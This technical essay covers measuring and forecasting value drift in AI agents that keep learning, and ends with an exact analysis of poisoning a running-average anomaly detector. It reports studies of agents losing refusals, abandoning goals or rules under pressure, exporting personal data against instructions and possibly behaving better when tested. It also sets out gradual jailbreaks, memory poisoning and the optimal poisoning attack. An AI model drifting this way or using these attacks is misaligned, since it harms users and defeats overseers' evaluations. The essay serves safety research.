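# Extrapolating the drift of a learning agent's values over many adversarial interactions

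## Agents that keep learning, and what it means for their values to drift

Value drift is a lasting change in how an AI system tends to behave when values are at stake, compared with the version its developer first released. A chatbot has drifted if it refused to write a phishing email in January but writes one on request in June. *Value Drift*, a short entry on the research discussion site Alignment Forum, also applies the term to people, whose goals change with experience, often in ways nobody intended.

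Until recently, a released language model could hardly drift. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers learned in training, which developers froze before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, so people use the same system that testers examined. If a system keeps learning after release, the test report describes an earlier version of it and becomes less reliable the longer the system learns.

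Developers can test a system again, but not after each of millions of conversations, and not separately for every user whose copy has learned something different, so they have to extrapolate. They measure how far the system's values moved over its first few hundred interactions, some of them with hostile people, and use that to predict where the values will be after a million.

### Where the learning accumulates

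*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts learning systems into three levels by where the learning accumulates. One product can combine them.

At the lowest level, learning happens within a single conversation. A language model reads the exchange so far (its context window) before each reply, so a correction in the second message can affect the tenth answer. The effect disappears when the session ends. All the big chatbots work this way.

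One level up, the system writes to a store that outlasts the session. The weights stay fixed, but the store changes the text the model reads before it answers. ChatGPT, for example, gained "saved memories" in April 2024 and mostly added to them when a user asked it to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles memories without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a much stronger version, meant for hundreds of millions of users and histories spanning several years. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported the launch in early June, with paying users in the United States getting it at once and free users to follow within weeks.

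At the highest level, the model's weights change in response to use. The closest thing to a commercial example is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, which also makes a code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from live sessions, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, and uses it to adjust all the weights. It then runs the updated model through its test suites and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. The full cycle takes about five hours.

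Whether this counts is debatable. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from their definition, and Cursor still tests each version before anyone uses it. Models that rewrite their own weights while serving users, with no release step, were still mainly research projects at the end of 2026. By contrast, conversation-level learning is everywhere, and persistent stores are very widely used.

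A study of drift should include memory stores as well as weights, because a store alone can make a system drift a long way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines "continual learning" more narrowly, as changes to the weights, and sets memory features aside because an operator can delete a bad document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad habit from a network. That difference matters for repairing a system, but it is a poor reason to leave stores out of a study of drift.

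*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. The researchers had a coding agent built on a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of software repair tasks for three rounds, each time distilling strategies from its own past attempts. They then put those strategies into its context and asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before the exercise to 54.4% afterwards, and the share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent or changed its weights. However, the "before" runs had no memory in the context, so some of the fall may come from the mere presence of extra text about completing coding tasks rather than from anything specific the agent had learned.

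Research on continual learning has broadened in the same direction. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the classical problem as training a network on one task after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. The survey now describes methods by when the learning happens, what carries it (weights are only one possibility) and what drives the update.

### The hidden state and the behavioural profile

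All three levels fit a single description. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the system a hidden state z, which contains whatever the past has left behind: earlier messages, stored memories, weights, settings. They count turns and sessions separately, but one running count t of interactions is enough to show the idea:

$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid z_t, x_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t)$$

At each step t, the system receives an input $x_t$ and draws an output $y_t$ from a distribution that depends on the input and the current state $z_t$. The environment returns feedback $r_t$, such as a complaint, a failed test or a click on "accept". An update rule U then combines the input, output, feedback and current state into the next state, $z_{t+1}$. In a frozen system, U leaves the state unchanged, so $z_t$ always equals $z_0$ and the same input always produces the same distribution of outputs.

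An agent's output also influences its next input. A user who is refused may rephrase the request, and an agent that opens a web page chooses what it reads next. The inputs are therefore not a fixed stream that can be sampled in advance, so a forecast has to account for how the environment reacts as well as how the agent learns.

The state itself is impractical as a measure of drift because it is enormous, it differs in kind from one system to the next, and most of its dimensions correspond to no recognisable behaviour. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they describe them by their traits instead of listing every past experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly project the state onto a behavioural profile $b_t$, a much shorter list of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do under given conditions, such as how readily it refuses or how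 honest it is).

Values, for the purpose of measuring drift, are propensities of this kind. Testers fix a measure at release and compute a drift score

$$D_t = d(b_t, b_0),$$

the distance on that measure between the current snapshot, a frozen copy of the system as it stands after t interactions, and the released one. For the agent of Shao and colleagues the score is 45 points if the measure is the refusal rate and 20 points if it is the success rate of harmful requests. That is the same agent with the same history, so a drift score without its measure says very little.

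This way of talking avoids the question of whether a language model has values in some deeper sense. But it leaves out a lot, including factual knowledge (such as a memorised password) and affordances (the tools and permissions that a deployment grants), both of which Pacchiardi and colleagues treat separately. An agent can become much more dangerous without any change in its propensities, for example when somebody gives it access to a bank account.

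Tests may also miss a change in the propensities themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises the possibility that a learning system comes to recognise the formal tone of an evaluation and behaves more cautiously there than elsewhere. The internal mechanism behind refusals could also decay for some time before any test score changes. Both are conjectures about continual learners, not findings, but they point to a general weakness of profiles: many different internal states can produce the same one. Two agents with a drift score of zero can respond quite differently to the next thousand inputs if one has stored something that no probe has tested yet.

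### How values come to change

An agent's values can drift through ordinary use, without any bad actors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. Some users push back when it refuses ("I'm a security professional"), and most of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns this pattern and gradually becomes less likely to refuse.

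Cursor has seen a milder version of this thought experiment in practice. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made and did not penalize it for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Its editing rate began to fall steeply until Jackson and colleagues noticed and changed the reward. Shao and colleagues produced a more harmful version in the laboratory. They gave models hand-written histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and leading models of 2025 then took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent responded to a person with a gunshot wound by reassuring them and advising them to breathe deeply.

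The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* attributes value drift to developers losing control over generalisation. A company can choose training tasks with good behaviour in mind before release, but afterwards the tasks come from the agent's job, and the agent becomes more like whatever does well at that job. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour becoming less honest about their hours.

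In an **attack**, someone chooses inputs to change the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons that gradually shifts a model's readiness to refuse. The best-known real case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users got to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. For agents with memory stores, *MemEvoBench* (2026) mixes correct and misleading entries in an agent's memory, across 7 domains and 36 types of risk, and tests whether the agent still acts safely.

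A single hostile message can look exactly like an innocent one, since a user who claims to be a security professional may be lying. An attack differs in how its messages depend on the system's state, because an attacker who can see how the system has changed chooses the next message accordingly. Ordinary users do not coordinate like that, so their past behaviour is some guide to their future behaviour, but an attacker's may be no guide at all because the attacker is free to hold back.

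An agent might also revise its values by reflecting on them. The forum post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The standard human example is a person who starts with common-sense morality and becomes a utilitarian. Triggers could include a conflict between two goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a situation where human preferences give no clear answer, a change in the agent's picture of the world, or a developer deliberately asking the agent to reflect.

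The post argues that agents are likely to develop a habit of questioning goals, because working out how to reach a goal sometimes means asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. This is its reply to the objection that an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without ever asking whether the goal is worth reaching. It concedes that whether the habit would extend to the highest goals is less clear, and that other researchers disagree. The case rests on argument and an analogy with human philosophers, which give little support for any estimate of how often this would happen. Conclusions that a model reached in a chat used to be lost when the chat ended, but an agent with a memory store can keep them.

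Finally, a change in one instance can reach others. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a process, also called "dreaming", that extracts patterns from the past sessions of several agents and stores them in memory. It was released as a research preview in May 2026, and developers can choose to review changes before they take effect. The process is meant to share useful lessons, but it would spread bad habits just as well. The forum post adds a selection argument from Alex Mallen: the values most likely to spread are those of agents that want long-term influence, because those agents have a motive to pass their values on. Agents that share a memory also can't be counted as independent trials when collecting statistics.

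How much this matters depends on how far the updates can go. In the forum post's terms, updates are bounded if something limits how far the agent can move from the version its developer tested, and unbounded otherwise. The post argues for bounded updates in readable text, for good reasons, but a limit helps only if it is tight enough. Shao and colleagues' coding agent stored everything it learned as text in its context, which anyone could have deleted, but its refusals still fell by almost half.

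### Forecasts, guarantees and monitors

Two more quantities turn the worry into a problem one can work on. The tolerance limit L is the drift score at which the system stops being acceptable. Statistics cannot supply it; somebody has to decide how much erosion of refusals, say, is too much. The horizon H is the number of interactions, counted from release, for which the answer has to hold. Testers know D up to the present t, usually at only a few points, and want the chance that it reaches L by H. If T is the first interaction at which the drift score is L or more, the quantity they want is

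$$P(T \le H \mid \text{measurements of } D \text{ up to } t).$$

This differs from the chance that the system is over the limit at H. A system that crosses L after 6,000 interactions and recovers by 10,000 does its damage in between, yet it would pass a single test at the end. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of memory evaluations in general. One score after a long history does not show when a change appeared, or whether it went away and came back. Repeated probes of the same tendency are better at showing this.

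The gap between t and H is usually large. In one simulation, Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds, which is more than most studies do. A person who starts five chats a day with an assistant will have had more than 5,000 after three years.

People who ask whether a learning system will "stay safe" may want any of three different things.

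A **forecast** is a probability, such as a 2% chance of reaching the limit L within a million interactions, given the record so far and an assumption about who will be talking to the system. A good forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the systems given a 2% chance do cross the limit. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption about future inputs, which an attacker has a strong incentive to violate.

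A **guarantee** means that D stays below L all the way to H for every sequence of inputs within stated limits, for instance every sequence in which the attacker controls at most a share v of the data. It makes no assumption about what the attacker will probably do. If one in a thousand ordinary histories would take D above L, the forecast for ordinary traffic is excellent, but there is no guarantee, because an attacker who finds one of those histories can supply it.

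A **monitor** has to raise an alarm early enough for someone to pause the learning or reset the system to an earlier state. It doesn't have to predict the distant future. Cursor's discovery of the falling editing rate is a small success of this kind, and it required neither a forecast nor a proof. The "drift bounds" that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests to regulators are also a form of monitoring, despite their name, because they would trigger a new evaluation when a system has moved too far rather than prove that it cannot move. Pacchiardi and colleagues want monitors that predict. These would be trained on histories from test sandboxes and would use a system's current state and upcoming inputs to estimate its resulting profile. Such a monitor is a forecaster even if it looks only one step ahead, so chaotic dynamics could defeat it, especially at long range.

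Monitors can also fail by raising the alarm too late. The alarm has to come before T by at least the time a response takes, so whether the monitor works depends on how fast D can move between probes. If testers probe every thousand interactions and a determined attacker needs only two hundred, they will find the drift after it has happened.

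## Measuring drift and extending it in a straight line

The simplest way to forecast drift is to calculate how fast a system has drifted so far and assume that it will continue at that rate. This takes two measurements and one multiplication, but the measurements are harder to make than they look, and the multiplication magnifies any errors in them.

### Probing a frozen copy

Testers first pause the learning and copy the system. They then give the copy and the released version the same fixed set of probes, such as a few hundred harmful requests that a well-behaved model would refuse. The difference between the two versions' scores is the drift score D(t) after t interactions.

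The pause is necessary because a probe is also an interaction and can change the agent. An assistant with a memory store might save a note about the first harmful request and answer the second one differently. Each probe should therefore run on a fresh copy of the same snapshot, and nothing that copy stores should reach the live system.

It is also better to rerun the released version than to look up its old score. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested the same unmodified model on different servers and got scores that differed by up to about 3 points, which is more than some real drift. Running both versions on one server removes that difference. It also removes many errors by the AI model that grades the answers, because if the grader is equally lenient with both versions, the leniency cancels when the scores are subtracted.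 A change that the grader cannot recognise still goes undetected.

A difference between two averages can hide a lot of movement. If ten requests in a thousand go from refusal to compliance and ten others go the other way, the refusal rate stays the same. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, counts the changes themselves:

$$C_k = \frac{\text{number of probes } x_i \text{ with } o_k(x_i) \neq o_{k+1}(x_i)}{N}$$

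Here N is the number of probes, k counts versions, and $o_k(x_i)$ is the kind of outcome that version k chooses for probe $x_i$, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human. The statistic is the share of requests on which two successive versions choose differently, which is 2% in the example. The comparison identifies requests to review, but it doesn't distinguish improvement from decline or detect an answer that gets worse without changing type. Randomness also inflates the statistic. If a model complies with each harmful request 1% of the time, at random, two runs will differ on about 2% of those requests even though the model hasn't changed.

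A fixed set of probes has a weakness: a learner may encounter the same requests in ordinary use and learn to handle exactly those. *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set alongside the permanent one. But fresh probes may simply be harder. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), written for medical devices that keep learning, deals with this by scoring both the new model and its predecessor on the new data, so that the difference reflects only the change in the model.

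The settings used to measure drift matter as much as the questions. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. Some of the test questions checked whether the model would turn down resources and access that its task did not require. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful and the model could reason before answering, it turned them down about as often as a copy trained only on good advice (1.2 points less, within the noise). With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a test in the default setting could miss large drift that affects some of the system's users.

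Averaging over different values can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found no clear change in the overall score, even though the score for turning down extra resources had fallen by about 18 points. Testers therefore need a separate D for each tendency they care about. None of these methods helps with a system that recognises when it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

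### Goal drift in agents with fixed weights

Several experiments have tracked drift step by step in agents whose weights never change. Only text in the context window accumulates, so these experiments provide little evidence about changes to weights.

In 2025, Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models of the previous year in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then traded for 30 simulated quarters while emails and news articles made the case for profit. No message told it outright to change its goal. The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

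$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ and $\phi_e$ are the shares of the available budget that the agent invested in goal-aligned stocks in the baseline run and the pressured run. An agent that invested 80% in these stocks at baseline and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. Each result is an average over 20 random seeds.

All four models drifted. When the system prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. Adding a few sentences to emphasize that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

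In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. But in the longest runs with added pressure, it failed to sell many of the wrong stocks it already held, so it scored 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction.

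To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. This produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, agents went wrong more often as the amount of nonsense increased. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant. If they are right, each lapse makes further lapses more likely by adding another example to the context.

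How much a coding agent drifts can depend on the direction of the pressure. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout. One rule told the agent to save time by using a cached login check instead of validating the user's token again. Comments in the code included arguments that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first but had broken it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

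The same asymmetry appeared in two other pairs of values. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 readily abandoned rules that went against security or privacy and mostly followed rules that supported them. Grok Code Fast 1 was the worrying exception. Under pressure, it sometimes exported personal data without anonymising it, against its instructions. With ten runs in each condition, a violation rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the broad contrasts are more reliable than the exact shape of any curve.

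These results also show that "goal drift" and value drift can move in opposite directions. An agent that breaks a rule to check a login properly has moved away from its instructions and towards the values it learned in training. This would count as deterioration on a drift score measured against the system prompt.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with models from 2025 and found essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure, except in the older GPT-4o-mini. The paper then tested whether the newer models would continue drift that had already begun, by giving them a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and running them for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift in the first test, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests.

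The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to prioritize medical need. Most models given a transcript in which the agent had already drifted returned to their assigned goal. The reason for the weaker effect is unclear, because the tests used only five seeds and sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

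The inherited drift is the most instructive finding for forecasting. A line fitted to thirty steps with a drift score of zero has a slope of zero, so it predicts no drift at any horizon. That prediction failed as soon as the context contained something new.

### How much of a change is noise

Language models can give different answers to the same question, and any set of probes is only a sample of the requests people might make. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Asking each question many times reduces prediction noise but not data noise. A smooth curve on one fixed set of probes therefore shows that the answers to those probes are stable, but a different set might give a different curve.

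A learning system adds a third source, its own history. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models five times each on ordinary question-and-answer data, changing only the random seed. They then gave every copy 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests after one training run and 82% after another with the same data and settings. Each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so chance in the answers is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Kaplan's repeated training runs agreed within their error bars, so the problem is not universal.

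Fraser and colleagues also tested the same copy repeatedly and found that scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Testers who estimate the noise at release and assume it stays constant may therefore be too confident in later readings.

Kaplan checks the test's own noise by having each version answer every probe twice. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how much apparent drift arises when nothing has changed. The smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error of a comparison. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan's test could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that started close to perfect, and of 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. For harmful requests, with only 35 questions, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

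Measuring drift in rare behaviour takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Replies to paraphrases of the same question are not independent, and using them multiplied the variance of Kaplan's comparisons by up to three. A better grader would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models themselves.

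### The line and its assumptions

Given a drift score and a slope, the forecast for horizon H is

$$\hat{D}(H) = D(t) + b\,(H - t),$$

where b is the drift per interaction. If testers have measured only the released version and the current one, the slope is simply $b = D(t)/t$, and the forecast becomes $D(t) \times H/t$. The standard error grows by the same factor:

$$SE\big(\hat{D}(H)\big) = \frac{H}{t}\; SE\big(D(t)\big)$$

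A horizon 100 times as long as the record makes the error 100 times as large.

This formula covers only sampling error and assumes that the drift follows a straight line. For that to hold, each interaction must move the system by the same amount on average, however far it has already drifted. Future inputs must also resemble past ones, and the drift must not affect its own speed, either directly or by changing what people ask.

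There are reasons to doubt all three. A refusal rate can't fall below zero, so drift has to slow down eventually. In the login experiment, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to 100% within nine tasks, and a line through those points would reach well over 100% by the twelfth. When Menon and colleagues changed the input, agents that had been steady began to drift. If Arike and colleagues are right about agents imitating their past behaviour, that imitation is feedback that the line leaves out. Even for a learner that only averages its data, the shape of the curve depends on how the learner forgets old examples.

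### A worked example

Suppose testers put 1,000 independently drawn harmful requests to the released version of an assistant, and it complies with 10 of them, or 1.0%. After 1,000 interactions, they draw another 1,000 requests, and the current snapshot complies with 16, or 1.6%. Compliance has risen by 0.6 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a difference between two separate samples:

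$$SE = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.010 \times 0.990}{1000} + \frac{0.016 \times 0.984}{1000}} \approx 0.0051$$

The standard error is about half a point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.4 to +1.6 points. The data are consistent with no drift, slight improvement, or compliance more than doubling.

Extending the line to 100,000 interactions, 100 times the length of the record, gives a forecast rise of 60 points, to a compliance rate of 61%. The interval runs from about −39 to +159 points. Nearly half of that range is impossible, because a rate that starts at 1% can fall by at most 1 point and rise by at most 99.

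The usual way to avoid impossible rates is to fit the line to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of compliances to refusals, because any log-odds value converts back to a rate between 0 and 100%. The same data then give a forecast interval from practically 0% to practically 100%, which is too wide to show where the system will end up.

Testers could narrow the interval by using more requests, but getting it down to plus or minus 5 points at 100,000 interactions would take nearly 400,000 independently drawn requests for each version.

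A cheaper improvement is to give both versions the same requests. Some requests are more tempting than others for any version of the system, and pairing removes that shared variation from the comparison. Miller's formula for the paired case is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two versions' scores on each request. In the best case for the example, the 10 original compliances all remain and 6 new ones appear. The interval for the change then shrinks to between +0.1 and +1.1 points, so there is now evidence of a real increase. If 9 requests switch to compliance and 3 switch back, the net change is the same but the interval includes zero again.

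Testers can also make each request several times and average the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant when testers compare their scores separately. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. On another programming test, averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints roughly doubled the strength of the evidence that one model was better than another. Averaging over five snapshots also works for a drifting system if it changes little between the first and the last, but it hides the drift if the system changes quickly.

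Extra snapshots between release and the present do less for the slope than one might expect. With measurements at times $t_i$, each with the same independent error σ, the standard error of a fitted slope is

$$SE(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}.$$

Snapshots near the mean time $\bar{t}$ add almost nothing to the sum. Eleven evenly spaced snapshots use five and a half times as many requests as two, but cut the error of the slope by only about a third. Putting all those requests at the two ends would cut it by more than half. The intermediate snapshots are still useful because they can show whether the drift is linear, which two snapshots can't do because a line fits any two points exactly.

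Waiting longer helps most. The table gives 95% intervals for each approach, assuming that compliance really does rise by 0.6 points per 1,000 interactions.

| Measurement | Change over the record (points) | Extended to 100,000 interactions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two snapshots, separate sets of 1,000 requests | −0.4 to +1.6 | −39 to +159 |
| Same 1,000 requests; 9 switch to compliance, 3 switch back | −0.1 to +1.3 | −8 to +128 |
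| Same 1,000 requests; 6 switch to compliance, none back | +0.1 to +1.1 | +12 to +108 |
| Eleven snapshots, separate sets of 1,000 requests | −0.1 to +1.3 | −7 to +127 |
| Two snapshots, 10,000 interactions apart, separate sets of 1,000 requests | +4.3 to +7.7 | +43 to +77 |

Only the forecast from the longest record stays within the possible range, and even that one depends on the assumption that the next 90,000 interactions will be like the first 10,000.

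### Drift that speeds up or levels off

Even a precisely measured slope will mispredict later drift if the rate of drift changes. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) describes a case in which drift sped up. Rath studied teams of language-model agents that divide up office tasks, and scored them with an index of 12 measures, including the consistency of their answers, their choice of tools and how often a human had to step in. The first 20 interactions were the baseline. The index fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. A straight line fitted to the first 100 interactions would have predicted a fall of 0.16 points over that later period, but the index fell by 0.38.

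These figures come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, not from observations of real agents, so the acceleration follows from the model's assumptions. The figures are also inconsistent. The index falls by 0.54 points over the two stretches alone, yet Rath reports that the fastest-falling of its four components lost only 46% in 500 interactions, and a weighted average cannot fall further than its worst component. The simulation illustrates how self-reinforcing drift would make a straight-line extrapolation fail, but it is not evidence that real agents drift this way.

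Experiments with real models suggest that drift within a conversation can level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far a model diverged from a reference model at each turn and found that the divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily. A line fitted to the first few turns of such a conversation would overestimate later drift.

The way testers measure can also determine whether they see a bend. Kaplan's experiment tested one set of trained models with reasoning off and with reasoning on. With reasoning off, compliance with the resource probes fell in a nearly straight line as the harmful share of the training data increased. With reasoning on, compliance stayed flat up to a share of 75% and then dropped by about 9 points at 90%. These curves plot compliance against the make-up of the training data, not against time.

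Forecasters in other fields have long known that straight trends tend to overshoot. A standard way to forecast sales or passenger numbers is Holt's linear method, which keeps running estimates of the current level and slope, gives recent data more weight, and extends the slope indefinitely. *Trend methods*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, notes that such forecasts tend to come out too high, especially at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) therefore added a damping factor φ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the slope a little at every step:

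$$\hat{D}_{t+h} = D_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b$$

Here h is the number of steps ahead and b is the slope per step. The forecast is a straight line when φ = 1 and levels off at $D_t + b\,\phi/(1-\phi)$ when φ is smaller.

The evidence for damping comes largely from comparisons on real data. In forecasting competitions, the organisers hold back the end of each series and test different methods' forecasts against it. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), for example, compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. *Why the damped trend works* cites Fildes's 2001 assessment that the damped trend is hard to beat when a forecaster has to use one method for every series. The paper adds that attempts to pick the best method for each series had not produced more accurate forecasts.

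Damping greatly lowers the forecast in the worked example. If one step is 1,000 interactions, the slope is 0.6 points per step, and the straight line predicts a compliance rate of 61% after 100,000 interactions. With φ = 0.98 the forecast is 27%, and with φ = 0.9 it is 7%. Two snapshots are not enough to estimate φ, so the choice among these forecasts would depend entirely on experience with other systems. There is hardly any such experience with learning agents, and experience with sales and population figures is a doubtful substitute because nobody is trying to push those figures in a harmful direction.

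The consequences of error also differ. A forecasting competition penalises overestimates and underestimates alike, but a developer who overestimates drift runs some unnecessary tests, while one who underestimates it may leave a harmful system in use. Damping is a sensible default for a best guess but a poor choice for a safety margin. If drift speeds up, a damped forecast will underestimate it by even more than a straight line would.

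### When a line is good enough

Most smooth curves are nearly straight over a short distance. A line is a fair forecast when the horizon is no more than about twice the length of the record, several snapshots already lie close to the line, the score is well away from its floor and ceiling, and neither the learning rule nor the users are about to change. In the worked example, extending the line from 1,000 to 2,000 interactions gives a compliance rate of 2.2%, with an interval from 0.2% to 4.2%, which is imprecise but still usable by a developer.

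The extrapolated line is most useful for deciding when to test again. Suppose the tolerance limit L is a rise of 5 points. The steepest slope within the 95% interval is about 1.6 points per 1,000 interactions, which would reach the limit after roughly 3,100 interactions. The next test should come well before then, and each new snapshot lengthens the record and gives a better estimate of the slope. This schedule is reliable only if future users resemble past ones. For example, the slope would not reflect an attacker who waited until after the first thousand interactions to act.

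## Poisoning a running average: a case that can be solved exactly

An anomaly detector is a program that flags unusual data. If its only memory is a single average, researchers can calculate its drift under attack instead of extrapolating it. The calculation has three versions, which differ in how the detector forgets and in how much of its data the attacker supplies. The drift is almost the same in all three after five hostile inputs, but after 10,000 the largest drift is nearly 200 times the smallest.

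### The detector and the best attack

The detector starts with n examples of normal data, such as ordinary requests to a web server, each converted into a list of numbers. It stores their mean, the centre c. When a new point x arrives, the detector accepts it if it lies within a fixed distance r of c and flags it otherwise. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector updates c with every point it accepts, but not with the points it flags.

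This updating makes poisoning possible. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), Nelson traces the problem to an email-virus detector built at Berkeley, whose designers had never considered that someone might contaminate its training data. Nelson and Joseph published the first growth law in 2006. Kloft and Laskov added the other two in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012, preprint 2010).

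The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request A that it currently flags. The attacker can't edit the stored data, but can send more. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and always knows where the centre is. They argue that security shouldn't depend on keeping a method secret, and that anyone who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can compute roughly the same mean.

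The drift score D is the distance that the centre has moved towards A, measured in radii:

$$D = \frac{(c - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

Here $c_0$ is the original centre and $a$ is the unit vector from $c_0$ towards $A$. A score of 1 means the centre has moved by one radius.

The best attack follows from the update rule. Any point that the detector accepts can be written as c + b, where b is no longer than r. If the new point gets weight w in the mean, the centre moves by wb, so D rises by

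$$\Delta D = w\,\frac{b \cdot a}{r}.$$

This is largest when b points straight at A and has length r. The attacker should therefore place each point on the edge of the accepted region, on the line towards A. The region then shifts slightly, and the next point goes on its new edge. Each attack point raises D by exactly w, so it remains to find w and the effect of the honest data that arrive in the meantime.

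### Three growth laws

Suppose first that the detector keeps all its data and that the attacker supplies every new point. The mean covers more points each time, so each new one counts for less. After i attack points,

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

This is Nelson and Joseph's result, and it implies that reaching a drift of D radii takes at least $n(e^D - 1)$ attack points. With n = 1,000, the minimum is about 1,700 points for the first radius, another 4,700 for the second and another 12,700 for the third. The drift has no upper limit, but each radius takes about 2.7 times as many points as the one before.

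The protection comes from the detector's growing inertia, which also prevents it from following legitimate changes in traffic. A practical detector has to forget. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector with a fixed memory of n points, in which every new point has weight 1/n however many came before it. The drift is then

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

The third radius now costs exactly as much as the first.

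This formula is exact if each new point replaces a point at the current mean, and it holds on average if the detector drops a stored point at random. A strict sliding window does worse because it drops the oldest points, which are the furthest behind in a long attack. Its centre ends up moving about 2/n per attack point.

Kloft and Laskov simulated a rule that keeps the memory diverse by dropping the stored point most similar to the new one. With a memory of 100 points and 500 attack points, drift was still linear. It was slow when the data had only a few dimensions, but faster than i/n when the data had many.

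The attacker has to adapt to move the centre this far. Suppose an attacker who can't see the centre sends 10,000 copies of the first attack point to a detector with a fixed memory of 1,000 points. The centre approaches that point, one radius from where it began, and goes no further. An adaptive attacker sending the same number of points moves the centre ten radii.

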